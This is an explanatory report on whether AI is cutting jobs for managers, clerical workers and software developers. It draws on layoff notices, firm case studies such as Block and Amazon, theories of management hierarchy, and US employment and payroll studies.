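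Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, looked into several layoffs that companies or reporters had blamed on AI. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on Block's Cash App team, wrote that the company had pushed AI on everyone with "very limited gains in productivity." Snap, the maker of Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April 2026, and its chief executive gave AI as the main reason. But an activist investor had been demanding lower costs, and about 150 of the jobs were in the augmented reality division. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI had been doing the work, the cuts would have fallen on programmers and other workers exposed to AI across the company.

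That test works less well for managers. A company that removes a layer of management would do so wherever it had too many managers, which might well be in one division. The pattern Narayanan and Kapoor found also comes from stories about software engineers, so it doesn't cover Cloudflare's cuts to managers and accountants.

In a Harvard Business Review survey of executives, 60 percent of firms had cut jobs in anticipation of AI, with 21 percent making large cuts and 39 percent making small or moderate ones. Only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI already in use. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says he asks companies planning AI layoffs whether they have a finished, tested AI application to do the work, and nine times out of ten they don't.

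New York requires employers to file a notice before a mass layoff or plant closing, and in March 2025 it added a box to the form for "technological innovation or automation." Employers that tick it then choose the technology, such as AI or robots. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026 one company had, the coffee maker Nespresso, for 46 workers. About 25,000 people in the state lost their jobs in layoffs over the period, so layoffs that employers attributed to AI or other automation made up about 0.2 percent of the total.

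Employers cite AI as a reason for layoffs more often when they aren't filling out a government form. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 946,000 layoffs announced by US employers in the first nine months of 2025, according to Roytburg. About 17,000 of them, or 1.8 percent, were explicitly attributed to AI. That is almost ten times New York's share, although the two counts cover different places and periods. Challenger attributed another 20,000 to automation and "technological updates," which may include some AI.

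### Why the records could understate AI's part

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may be underreporting, though they know of no specific evidence for it. A company that ticks New York's box gains nothing and risks bad publicity and questions from politicians, and if it leaves the box blank, probably nobody will challenge it. In shareholder letters the incentives are reversed, because investors like to hear that AI has made a company more efficient. The state's records are therefore likely to understate AI's role, and shareholder letters are likely to overstate it.

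Layoff notices also don't record most of the ways a manager's job can disappear. At Gusto's small firms, managers often left voluntarily and weren't replaced. Google could move a manager to another job, as Block did with 193 managers. None of these people would appear in a mass layoff notice, even if AI were the only reason the firm could spare them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that AI reduces jobs mainly through slower hiring, not layoffs. If so, New York's 46 workers are good evidence against AI-driven mass layoffs, but weak evidence about AI's effect on the number of managers.

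The other objection is that cuts made in anticipation of AI are still caused by AI. Block cut managers in February 2026 because Dorsey expected AI to coordinate the company. Some of them would probably still have their jobs if AI had never been invented, even if it was not yet doing their work.

Job cuts made in anticipation of AI count toward the order in which people lose jobs, but they are almost no evidence of what AI can do, because executives can be wrong. Commonwealth Bank found out within weeks that it had been wrong to cut 45 phone staff, because customers kept calling. A company that wrongly cuts its managers may take much longer to notice, because the results are slower decisions or two teams building the same thing, and customers don't call to complain about those.

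Job cuts that fund AI spending are harder to classify. If Amazon cut a manager to pay for a data center, AI caused the cut in the sense that the money went to AI. But the data center doesn't do the manager's work, so the company could as easily have cut an engineer, a recruiter or a warehouse. This kind of cut should fall on whoever a firm thinks it can best do without, so it isn't evidence of which jobs AI is suited to do.

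At the named firms, AI seems to have been doing very few of the managers' jobs when the firms cut them. Expectations about AI probably contributed to the cuts at Block, and perhaps at Cloudflare. Overhiring and cost are enough to explain the cuts at Google, Meta and Intuit, and Amazon's first rounds. A better estimate would need the number of managers and staff at each firm before and after the cuts, and a list of the tasks that AI took over. None of the firms has published this information.

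### What happened after the cuts

In August 2026, Dorsey said that Block was developing and releasing products faster with nearly half its staff gone, and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). In the third quarter, Block's gross profit rose 22 percent from a year earlier and its adjusted operating income rose 92 percent.

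The layoffs explain part of that, since paying 4,000 fewer salaries lowers costs. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise almost entirely to lending through Cash App, where new consumer loans grew by 40 percent to $19 billion. More borrowing is not evidence that AI coordinates a company well. The results do show that Block kept growing for at least two quarters after losing so many people, which many of its critics would not have predicted.

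Block has rehired few of the people it laid off. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reported that the company took back about four within a few weeks, and that one of them said Block had called the layoff a clerical error. This is a much smaller reversal than Klarna's return to human customer service. Ahuja expected Block to keep hiring, but mainly in sales and AI engineering.

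Ahuja acknowledged that the people who stayed would have more work in the near term and that losing so many colleagues would be hard on them. Block offered Takeda a 75 percent raise to stay, which suggests it worried about losing more people, but she turned it down and quit. Hers is one person's experience, and accounts like it are easier to find than measurements of burnout before and after a firm removed its managers.

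Larger teams don't necessarily exhaust managers. Dorsey and Botha say one leader can manage three to eight people well, and the average manager in Gusto's data has nearly six. Strain is more likely where a manager has gone from eight people to 15, or has taken on extra people on top of a full-time job.

Gusto found that industries with more managers had higher productivity per worker. This doesn't prove that managers make workers more productive, because industries such as restaurants and software differ in many other ways. But it does count against the idea that managers are mostly overhead.

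Flattening may also hurt firms later because fewer employees will have learned the job. Nich Tremper, an economist at Gusto, points out that junior employees in particular need the training that comes from working closely with a manager. Korn Ferry has warned that firms without middle managers lose a "vital link" with their employees. Max Martina, who runs a leadership consulting firm, told Goldman that the biggest risk was a shortage of experienced leaders in ten years. Under Block's plan, player-coaches are responsible for the training and are also expected to write code.

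## Does AI reduce the need for managers?

We can't tell from the cuts at Amazon and Block whether a company with AI needs fewer managers unless we know which tasks AI took over. *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) lists Moderna and McKinsey among firms that are removing layers of management while they bring in AI agents, but the same limitation applies to them. Economists' theories of hierarchy suggest that AI could let each manager supervise more people. The few studies of real firms also suggest this, but their evidence is limited and comes from before AI agents could do much office work.

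### What managers spend their time on

Suppose Lena, one of the freight company's managers, supervises six dispatchers and spends six hours a week on each, or 36 hours in total. The hours are invented, but most managers do all five kinds of work.

| Part of the work | Hours per dispatcher | Could AI take it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing information up and down | 1.5 | Mostly |
| Scheduling and tracking | 1.5 | Mostly |
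| Solving problems the staff can't | 1.5 | Partly |
| Judging and developing people | 1 | Very little |
| Answering for results | 0.5 | No |

AI is already good at turning emails, meeting notes and project trackers into a status report, but it can only pass on what somebody has recorded. If a dispatcher tells a manager in the parking lot that a driver is about to quit, the weekly summary won't include it.

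AI could also do much of the scheduling and tracking, but even the best model in the ORGWorld test failed on some simulated workdays. Lena would have to check its work because she wouldn't know in advance which days would go wrong.

Some of the dispatchers' questions could go to AI instead of Lena. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Lilli, an AI system at McKinsey that answers junior employees' questions so that they rely less on senior staff. Similarly, the AI assistant for customer support agents helped new agents catch up with experienced ones. Problems that nobody at the firm has met before are harder for AI to solve.

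AI can count late deliveries and draft an annual review. But a manager has to work out whether a slow dispatcher is struggling or just has the worst routes, and the dispatcher has to accept that judgment as fair. If the night shift loses a big customer, the operations director will ask the manager why. A firm will want a person to be responsible for such losses, because it gains nothing by demoting an AI system.

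If AI took over all the information work and tracking, Lena would need three hours a week for each dispatcher instead of six, so she could supervise 36 ÷ 3 = 12 people.

### Why firms have layers

Most economic work on the subject starts from a theory that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000. It explains hierarchy as a way to save on knowledge:

1. Workers meet many common problems and a few rare ones.
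2. Teaching every worker to solve the rare ones would be expensive, and most workers would seldom use what they had learned.
3. Workers therefore learn to solve the common problems and pass the others up to a manager who knows more. That manager passes the hardest ones up again.
4. A manager has only so many hours, which limits how many workers one manager can help.

In the simplest version, managers do nothing but solve the problems that workers pass up:

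span = manager's hours ÷ (problems passed up per worker × hours per problem)

A manager who has 36 hours a week for workers' problems can supervise six workers if each brings six problems a week and each problem takes an hour. AI could double that number to 12 by summarizing each problem and finding the relevant records, if this cut the manager's time per problem to half an hour. The number would also double if workers with AI solved half of their problems themselves and passed up only three each.

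Easier communication can also increase the number of questions, because a firm can hire people who know less and ask experts more often. Xu and colleagues expect this to happen when firms give AI to their experts. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) cites earlier research showing that information technology tends to move decisions down to lower levels, while communication technology tends to move them up. AI is both kinds of technology, so its effect on who decides is hard to predict.

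Garicano's theory leaves out some of what managers do. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) describes other theories, in which managers monitor their staff or layers give people promotions to work toward. An AI system that answers questions does not replace those promotions. In the paper's data on American public companies, firms with more layers promoted more people from within and kept their employees longer. They were also more profitable, although they had less revenue per employee and higher overhead costs. These are correlations, but they make it harder to dismiss management layers as waste.

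### How many managers a wider span saves

Suppose a company has 1,296 staff who aren't managers. It needs enough managers to supervise them, enough to supervise those managers, and so on up to one person at the top.

| Layer | Span of 6 | Span of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who supervise staff | 216 | 108 |
| Next layer up | 36 | 9 |
| Next layer up | 6 | 1 |
| Top | 1 | none needed |
| **Total managers** | **259** | **118** |

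Doubling the span of control removes one of the four layers and 141 managers, or 54 percent of them. The cut is more than half because the managers who are removed no longer need managers of their own.

In a large company, the number of managers is roughly the number of staff divided by one less than the span, so the savings shrink as spans widen. Going from 12 to 24 would eliminate only about another 62 managers. Going from three to six, roughly the change in Gusto's small firms between 2019 and 2025, would eliminate about 390 in a company this size. Firms that widened their spans before they had useful AI have therefore already made the largest cuts.

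### Three models of what AI changes

Three recent papers model what AI would do to a hierarchy under stated assumptions. None of them tests its predictions on data from firms, so they are not evidence of AI's actual effects.

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, explain why middle managers might be the most vulnerable. In their model, a firm gives each task to whoever can do it most cheaply, whether a person or an AI system, after adding a cost for the risk of mistakes. People cost more at each higher level, so the firm saves more by replacing them. But replacing senior people is also riskier, because they carry more legal responsibility and make the strategic decisions. Banerjee and colleagues multiply the two factors to get an index of the pressure to replace people at each level. Here is an example with invented numbers:

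| Level | Saving from replacing a person | Feasibility | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Senior managers | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| First-line managers | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Staff | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The pressure peaks in the middle, but if the chief executive's feasibility were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the score would be 2.4 and the peak would move to the top. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the pattern that produces the middle peak rather than deriving it from their cost equations. Their model also leaves out how workers refer hard problems upward, which is why firms have managers in Garicano's theory.

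Xu and colleagues build on Garicano's work, but the AI in their model makes confident mistakes that only someone who knows the subject can spot. They consider four cases, in which AI either does the work or helps a person do it, at the level of workers or of the experts above them. In all four, the span of control first narrows and later widens.

When AI does the workers' tasks, the span might narrow and then widen. For example, a firm has 60 analysts and 10 experts, a span of six analysts per expert. AI takes over a third of the analysts' work and the firm keeps 40 of them, but it still needs all 10 experts for the difficult cases, so the span falls to four. As AI improves, the firm employs only 30 analysts, who know more and can check AI's work themselves. They pass up so few problems that three experts are enough, and the span rises to 10. In the other three cases, the span narrows early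 because firms hire less knowledgeable workers, who need more help.

A firm's span can narrow without the firm hiring more managers. In the example, it has the same number of experts and fewer analysts. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9 to 10 percent within six quarters, while senior employment barely changed. This fits the early stage of the model, although senior employees aren't necessarily managers. Xu and colleagues advise firms not to flatten in advance, because they would lose experts just when they had the most AI output to check.

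Farach, who works at Microsoft, asks how wide spans could eventually become. In this model, each person on a team takes up some of the manager's time. AI can shrink the routine part but not a remainder of decisions that need a person:

time per person = floor + routine time ÷ (1 + AI's effect)

The floor is the time those decisions take. Farach means choices that are hard to reverse and whose alternatives nobody can easily test first, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story. For Lena, suppose the floor is the 1.5 hours a week she spends judging and developing each dispatcher and answering for the results, and the other 4.5 hours are routine.

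| AI divides routine time by | Hours per dispatcher | Span | Span if all six hours were routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 18 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 18.5 | 60 |
| Any number, however large | at least 1.5 | at most 24 | no limit |

Lena could never supervise more than 24 people, however good AI became at the routine work, so the company with 1,296 staff would still need about 56 managers.

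Farach assumes the floor and has not measured it in any firm. The closest evidence in the paper is a benchmark of decisions in software and research projects. AI models chose correctly 62 percent of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21 percent when it would emerge after much more work. Farach cautions that the benchmark doesn't measure how much of a manager's time such decisions take. The floor could also fall if firms found cheap ways to try both options. A software team can have AI build two versions of a feature and compare them, but the freight company can't repeat the same spring to compare building the feature with fixing the system.

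In Farach's model, managers' spans of control only widen as AI improves, because the model leaves out the time people spend catching AI's mistakes. In Xu and colleagues' paper, spans narrow at first, partly because of that time.

### What studies of firms have found

Ewens and Giroud provide the most direct evidence. They counted the layers of hierarchy in more than 3,100 American public companies between 2016 and 2023, using online resumes to track how people moved between jobs inside each firm. Their method ranks associates above analysts if analysts often become associates but the reverse is rare, and it puts two jobs in the same layer if people move between them in both directions.

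Ewens and Giroud found that firms had fewer layers of hierarchy after adopting AI. They measured adoption by the share of a firm's job advertisements that ask for AI skills, and compared each firm with itself over time. Their main result covers all the firms in the study, but the AI test covers only 1,491 of them. Layers fell with adoption under all four versions of the measure, but each result was significant only at the 10 percent level, which means that chance alone would produce one that strong up to a tenth of the time. The four results are also not independent, because every version uses job advertisements. Ewens and Giroud call the tests under-powered.

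The estimated effect is small too. If AI's share of a firm's job advertisements rose by five percentage points, the firm would have about 3 percent fewer layers, or 0.3 of a layer in a firm with ten. The October 2025 version of the paper gave an average of ten layers, but a revised version by Ewens and Giroud, covering 3,454 firms, gives six. The AI result remained after the revision, but the number of layers depends heavily on the method.

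Comparing each firm with itself over time rules out that flat firms simply adopt more AI, but the result could still come from a new chief executive who hires AI specialists and removes a layer of management in the same year. Job advertisements also show which firms hire people to build AI systems, but not which firms have staff who just use Claude or ChatGPT. And a firm can remove a layer without employing fewer managers, if it moves them to other management jobs.

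*Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, by Tania Babina and three other economists, reports a similar pattern. As firms invested in AI, the share of junior employees rose and the shares of middle managers and senior staff fell. The paper measures AI investment from resumes and job postings. Ewens and Giroud took their measure of adoption from the same group of economists, so any flaw in it would affect both studies.

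A falling share of middle managers also doesn't mean that any of them lost their jobs. If a firm with 1,000 employees and 100 middle managers hires 250 junior people, the managers' share drops from 10 to 8 percent. This is plausible, since Banerjee and colleagues cite other work by Babina's group showing that firms that invest in AI tend to grow.

Ordinary software might explain some of the flattening. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* uses job listings and online profiles matched to 3,017 public firms to study tools that let teams coordinate their work in real time. It argues that a technology's effect on firms' use of managers depends on how much it increases managers' capacity to supervise and how much it reduces their staff's need for supervision. On that basis, it predicts that collaboration tools will reduce firms' use of managers.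 Firms that hire AI specialists have probably also bought such tools, so a study that looks only at job advertisements for AI skills would attribute the tools' effects to AI.

### Is directing AI agents a form of management?

Some people think AI will spread management work to more people instead of reducing it. Ozar (2026), a hotel manager who later moved into technology, argues this from experience in *When You Work with AI, You're a Middle Manager*. People who used to build things now tell an AI system in plain English what to build and worry about whether the result is good enough. They didn't choose the AI, can't set the budget and have no say in the company's strategy. Ozar concludes that they have become middle managers, whatever their title.

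The comparison holds for most of Lena's work. Someone who directs agents has to pass on information, track progress, solve the problems the agents can't and answer for the results. Developing people mostly disappears, since an agent has no career. Choosing a better model or writing clearer instructions is a little like it, though.

Directing agents also takes time, which limits how many one person can handle. Suppose Owen, the freight company's developer, needs three hours a week to brief each agent and check its work. The 15 hours a week he used to spend coding with AI would then cover five agents. Farach points out that monitoring agents may take much the same effort as monitoring people, but that nobody should assume the two are the same without testing it.

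Most of this work would not show up in counts of managers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would still classify Owen as a software developer. If agents replaced three of Lena's dispatchers, her official span would fall from six to three, even if she was responsible for as much work as before.

Still, this would do little for managers who lose their jobs. In Xu and colleagues' model, people can check AI's work only in subjects they know, so a developer like Owen would direct a coding agent, rather than a manager whose main skill was coordination. Ozar isn't optimistic about the new middle managers either, because companies in financial trouble tend to cut middle managers early.

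### The prediction of 1958

In 1958, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in the Harvard Business Review that computers would thin out middle management. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) explains the reasoning behind this and similar forecasts. The forecasters thought that middle managers mainly carried information between the top of a company and its operations, and that computers would let executives bypass them. Most of the remaining middle managers would do more routine work and a few would move up, leaving the company shaped like an hourglass. Dorsey and Botha's plan for Block is based on much the same idea of what managers do.

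In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, Drucker recalled that middle management began to boom just as experts were predicting it would disappear by 1980. The boom lasted about twenty years.

Studies of computerization gave mixed results. When a shoe manufacturer computerized its planning and merchandising, its number of clerical workers fell by 17 percent and its number of managers rose by more than 22 percent. A study of 254 state and local governments found that automation added levels of management. But in 19 insurance companies, computers reduced the number of management levels. Between 1975 and 1985, American industries that invested more in information technology also employed fewer managers. Pinsonneault and Kraemer note that only one of the studies that found a decline defined "middle management."

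One explanation for the growth is that computers took over only the work of passing information along, and managers used the time they saved for decisions and analysis they had neglected. A study of 53 state employment agencies found this at several levels of management. As automation freed lower-level managers from routine tasks, their bosses delegated some work to them, and the bosses' own superiors did the same.

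Large companies did eventually become flatter. In *The Flattening Firm*, Rajan and Wulf (2003) studied about 300 American firms from 1986 to 1999 and found that more managers came to report directly to the chief executive, with fewer levels between the chief executive and division heads. But they also saw chief executives giving division heads more authority, whereas Leavitt and Whisler's followers had expected computers to move decisions to the top.

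The failed prediction is only weak evidence that AI won't reduce the need for managers, because a computer in 1958 could process payroll records but couldn't read a chain of emails and work out which project was late. The history is more useful as a guide to what firms do when computers save managers time. Pinsonneault and Kraemer concluded that top executives tended to cut middle managers where they controlled both the computers and the organization. Where those decisions were spread out, middle managers used computers to increase their own numbers. At Block, the chief executive decided on both the AI system and the new structure. In a company where each department buys its own AI tools, managers may well use the time they save to start new projects and ask for more staff.

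## What has happened to jobs in the three groups?

In the latest US figures, clerical employment is falling and the number of managers is rising. Software employment is still growing, but much more slowly than before late 2022. Amazon, Block and the other firms that have cut managers or support staff employ a small part of the US workforce, so national totals could easily rise despite their cuts. Employers have mostly adjusted by hiring fewer people, especially people in their early twenties, rather than by increasing layoffs.

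| | Clerical workers | Managers | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US jobs, May 2025 | 17.8 million | 11.1 million | 1.7 million |
| Recent change | down about 3% in a year | up about 2% in a year | up about 1% a year since late 2022 |
| Workers aged 22–25 | fewer in customer support | no separate figure | down nearly 20% from 2024 |
| Official projection, 2025–35 | down 4.0% | below +7.3% | up 10% |

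The columns don't match perfectly. The recent change for developers covers a broader group of people who write code at work, and the projection for developers includes software testers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' August 2026 announcement of its projections gave no figure for managers as a group, but computer and mathematical occupations ranked fifth of the 22 groups with 7.3 percent growth, and managers weren't among the top five.

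### Fewer clerks, more managers

Office and administrative support made up 11.4 percent of all jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025*. The Bureau's figure a year earlier was 11.8 percent. Total employment grew 0.8 percent over that year, so the number of office and administrative support jobs fell by about 2.6 percent, or nearly half a million. Because the Bureau rounds the shares to one decimal place, the fall could be anywhere from about 2 to 3.5 percent.

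Customer service accounts for more than a quarter of that. The number of representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. Secretaries other than medical, legal and executive ones lost 31,030 jobs, or 1.8 percent.

The same article tracked 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs in total, that the Bureau had listed in 2024 as examples of work it expected AI to affect. Employment in the 18 fell 0.2 percent while total employment grew 0.8 percent. The list includes medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing quickly because healthcare is. Employment in the other 17 occupations fell 1.6 percent, for the second year running. That is about 150,000 jobs, and customer service alone could explain most of the loss. Medical secretaries answer phones, book appointments and keep records much as other secretaries do, so their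 growth suggests that demand for healthcare has so far mattered more to their jobs than what AI can do.

AI probably didn't cause all of the clerical decline. Some of the work may have moved abroad, and the timing also points to other causes. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series in the Federal Reserve's economic database, gives the number of women working full time in office support:

| Year | Women working full time in office support |
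|---|---|
| 2020 | 8.76 million |
| 2021 | 8.88 million |
| 2022 | 9.12 million |
| 2023 | 8.74 million |
| 2024 | 8.59 million |

More than two-thirds of the fall since 2022 had happened by 2023, ChatGPT's first full year and the year before Klarna announced its chatbot. Much of that first drop looks like the end of a post-pandemic hiring spree. Newer figures are too noisy to support firm conclusions. According to FRED, 3.83 million men worked full time in office support in early 2026, almost the same as a year earlier, but the number had changed by nearly 300,000 between two quarters of 2025.

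By contrast, managers' share of all jobs rose from 7.1 to 7.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, which means their number grew by roughly 2 percent. Even if Amazon cut 3,000 managers in its October round, that would be about one in every 3,700 in the country. Growth elsewhere could also hide cuts of middle managers at large firms, because the Bureau counts the managers of clinics and restaurants together with those at Amazon.

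The rise in the total number of managers is harder to explain, because managers at the small firms in Gusto's data now supervise nearly twice as many people as in 2019. This may partly be because Gusto counts who reports to whom, while the Bureau classifies people by what they plan or direct. A manager who loses a team but keeps the budget could drop out of Gusto's count and stay in the Bureau's.

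Product managers coordinate work at technology companies by deciding what a team should build and keeping the people building it in agreement, though many supervise nobody. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which uses data on openings at more than 9,000 of these companies, found more open jobs for product managers in November than at any time in nearly four years. Their openings have grown 56 percent since the start of 2023, compared with 43 percent for engineers. Companies haven't hired more product managers overall, but product managers' share of hiring in the main product jobs rose from 16 percent in 2021 to 21 percent. If AI were already replacing coordinators ahead of engineers, openings and hiring should have shifted away from product managers.

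### How the Federal Reserve study counted coders

In the most careful study of software jobs, *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto looked for a change in the number of coders after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, adjusted to match the more reliable totals that employers report.

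O*NET rates how important programming is to most occupations on a scale from 1 to 5. Crane and Soto defined coders as workers in the ten occupations that scored above 2.76, which together have about 3.7 percent of US jobs. These occupations include database administrators and some physicists as well as programmers, but not managers of computer departments.

O*NET gives software developers no programming score, so Crane and Soto had to decide separately whether to include them. Developers would have scored fairly low based on O*NET's list of their tasks, most of which involve design and meeting customers. Crane and Soto included them anyway, because developers who describe their own duties in surveys mostly describe hands-on coding. The surveys give reason to doubt the Bureau's statement that writing code isn't a developer's main responsibility, and Owen at the freight company, who codes for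 16 hours out of 40, may code less than a typical developer.

The number of coders grew about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT's release and has grown about 1 percent a year since. In industries where more than a tenth of the workforce are coders, growth fell from about 6 percent a year to roughly zero.

AI is only one possible reason. Interest rates started rising in March 2022, and people who had shopped and entertained themselves online during the pandemic went back to spending elsewhere. Employment in software publishing, which had grown almost 9 percent a year before the pandemic, has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. A software company that shrinks because it loses customers needs fewer coders, but also fewer salespeople and accountants.

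Crane and Soto used that observation to separate a bad time for software companies from a bad time for coders:

1. For each industry, they took its share of the country's coders.
2. They measured how fast the rest of that industry's workforce grew, leaving the coders out.
3. They multiplied the two and added up the results for all industries. This gives the growth that coders would have had if every industry had kept the same mix of staff.
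4. They compared that with what actually happened, and treated the gap as something specific to coding.

As a formula,

expected growth = sum over industries of (share of coders × growth of the industry's other staff)

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the country has 1,000 coders in two industries.

| Industry | Coders at the start | Growth of other staff | Coders expected | Coders a year later |
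|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software companies | 600 | −5% | 570 | 552 |
| Banks | 400 | +2.5% | 410 | 398 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 980 | 950 |

The number of coders fell by 50. Twenty of those jobs disappeared because one industry shrank, and salespeople there lost jobs too. The other 30 disappeared because both industries now employ fewer coders for the same number of other staff.

### What the study found

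The slump in the industries that employ coders explains little of the slowdown in coder employment. Annual growth in coder employment fell by 3.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, and 3.2 points of that remained after Crane and Soto controlled for the industry slump. The slump matters more in industries with many coders, where it accounts for 2.7 points of a 6.2-point slowdown. Leaving out the pandemic, or the years 2022 and 2023, gives overall estimates between 3.0 and 4.4 points.

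As a check, they ran the same calculation for the fifth of workers least exposed to AI. If the method were only picking up something unusual about the economy after 2022, that group should have shown a slowdown too, but in most versions of the calculation it didn't.

Starting from about 5.8 million coders, a shortfall of 3 percent a year for three years leaves 5.8 × 0.97³, or about 5.3 million, 500,000 fewer than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto warn against concluding that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs. Many of the people who would have become coders found other work, some of it perhaps in jobs that now involve coding, and the estimate ignores any jobs that AI created elsewhere. Total coder employment is still higher than in 2022. Crane and Soto found no matching change in coders' wages.

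The evidence that AI caused the slowdown is weaker than the evidence for the slowdown itself. The gap between actual and expected employment became large only in mid-2024. That would fit firms waiting to see whether the tools worked, but the change dates to June 2022 in a formal test, five months before ChatGPT. A tax change in 2022 also made software development more expensive, because companies could no longer deduct its full cost at once. The tax change should have mattered less in industries with few coders, but the slowdown appears there too, at about 3 points. The results also depend on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, most estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

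Even a solid estimate wouldn't show that AI was doing the work the missing coders would have done. A firm that expects AI to write its code next year may stop hiring now, as the freight company did when it left a payroll job unfilled.

Payroll records give a gloomier picture than the household survey. ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. The different data sources may explain some of the gap, as may Crane and Soto's use of a much wider group than developers.

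Whether AI appears to have affected clerks or coders first depends heavily on the baseline. The number of clerical jobs has fallen and the number of coding jobs has not, but clerical work was already shrinking before AI, while growth in coding jobs is well below its earlier rate. Crane and Soto didn't apply their method to today's clerks, so their study can't show which occupation AI has set back further.

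### More openings, fewer hires

Job postings react faster than employment. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US postings for software developers rose almost 15 percent between late February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, and the middle of 2026. Total postings fell 7 percent over the same period. Software postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level. They were therefore about 37 percent below it when the rise began, and have recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

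The rebound goes beyond software. Between May 2022 and May 2026, job postings fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, though that decline started before ChatGPT. In the last of those four years, the most exposed occupations generally recovered most. Indeed thinks AI agents may have started to create demand for exposed workers, but a partial recovery from a deep fall would produce the same pattern without AI.

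Senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase in developer postings in the year to May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37 percent (some jobs are in both groups). Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) also reports that senior roles already made up 69.3 percent of all developer postings in early 2026, the highest share of any field. If both figures use the same definition of "senior," postings for other developers grew about as fast as senior ones. Across the whole economy, only about 14 percent of postings are senior, and entry-level postings fell 7.5 percent in the year to May.

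By late 2026 the recovery in software jobs seemed to be ending. In Rachitsky's data, open engineering jobs at technology companies grew 29 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025, but only 2.5 percent in the past year, and there were fewer in November than in March. Demand for recruiters was at a record high, which Rachitsky sees as a possible sign that engineering jobs will pick up again.

Actual hiring looks worse. Companies in the United States hired about 113,000 software engineers in the 12 months to April 2026, less than half of the 239,000 at the 2022 peak, and the number has fallen every year since that peak. Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen 44 percent while hires have fallen 17 percent. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find, but companies may also be leaving advertisements up for longer or being pickier about whom they accept.

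Openings also jumped in other white-collar fields in the autumn. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that employers had 214,000 more openings in October than in September. Finance and insurance added 162,000 openings and professional and business services added 108,000, so the rest of the economy had about 56,000 fewer. One month of data is weak evidence. The hiring rate stayed at 3.4 percent, and layoffs remained near their historic low.

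### Young workers and the payroll study

The most widely cited evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from ADP's payroll records, which cover millions of workers month by month. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used the 2023 ratings to sort occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, then tracked employment in each group by age. They suspected that young workers would show the effects of AI first.

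The August 2026 revision of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has data through June. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grown about 10 percent in the other three. The paper reports a 19 percent gap, meaning that employment in the exposed groups is 81 percent (0.89 ÷ 1.10) of what it would be if it had kept pace. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Nearly half of the current gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19 percent of the exposed young workers lost their jobs.

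Older workers in the same occupations show no such gap. Firms seem to have hired fewer young people without dismissing more of them. The losses were in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they use it to augment their own work. Young people also lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that people learn mainly by doing.

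The pattern appears in both software and back-office work. In its account of the study, ADP Research names software development and customer support as fields where employment of early-career workers had declined substantially. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20 percent from 2024. But the gap in the payroll study remains when Brynjolfsson and his coauthors exclude technology firms and all computer occupations, so young clerks and other office workers must account for some of it.

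Brynjolfsson and his coauthors list several problems themselves:

- The gap gets smaller when they compare people with similar education. Exposed jobs tend to need more of it, so a bad few years for graduates in general could look like an effect of AI.
- Some of the differences began before many people used generative AI.
- The gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.
- When they allow for each firm's overall hiring, the results point the same way but depend more on how they set up the calculation.

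The last of these matters because firms with many exposed workers may have stopped hiring for all jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the patterns as descriptive, not as an estimate of AI's effect. As evidence that AI may have contributed, they point out that the gap kept growing well after interest rates had peaked. They also note that exposed young workers were back in roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline is more than a return to normal after the pandemic.

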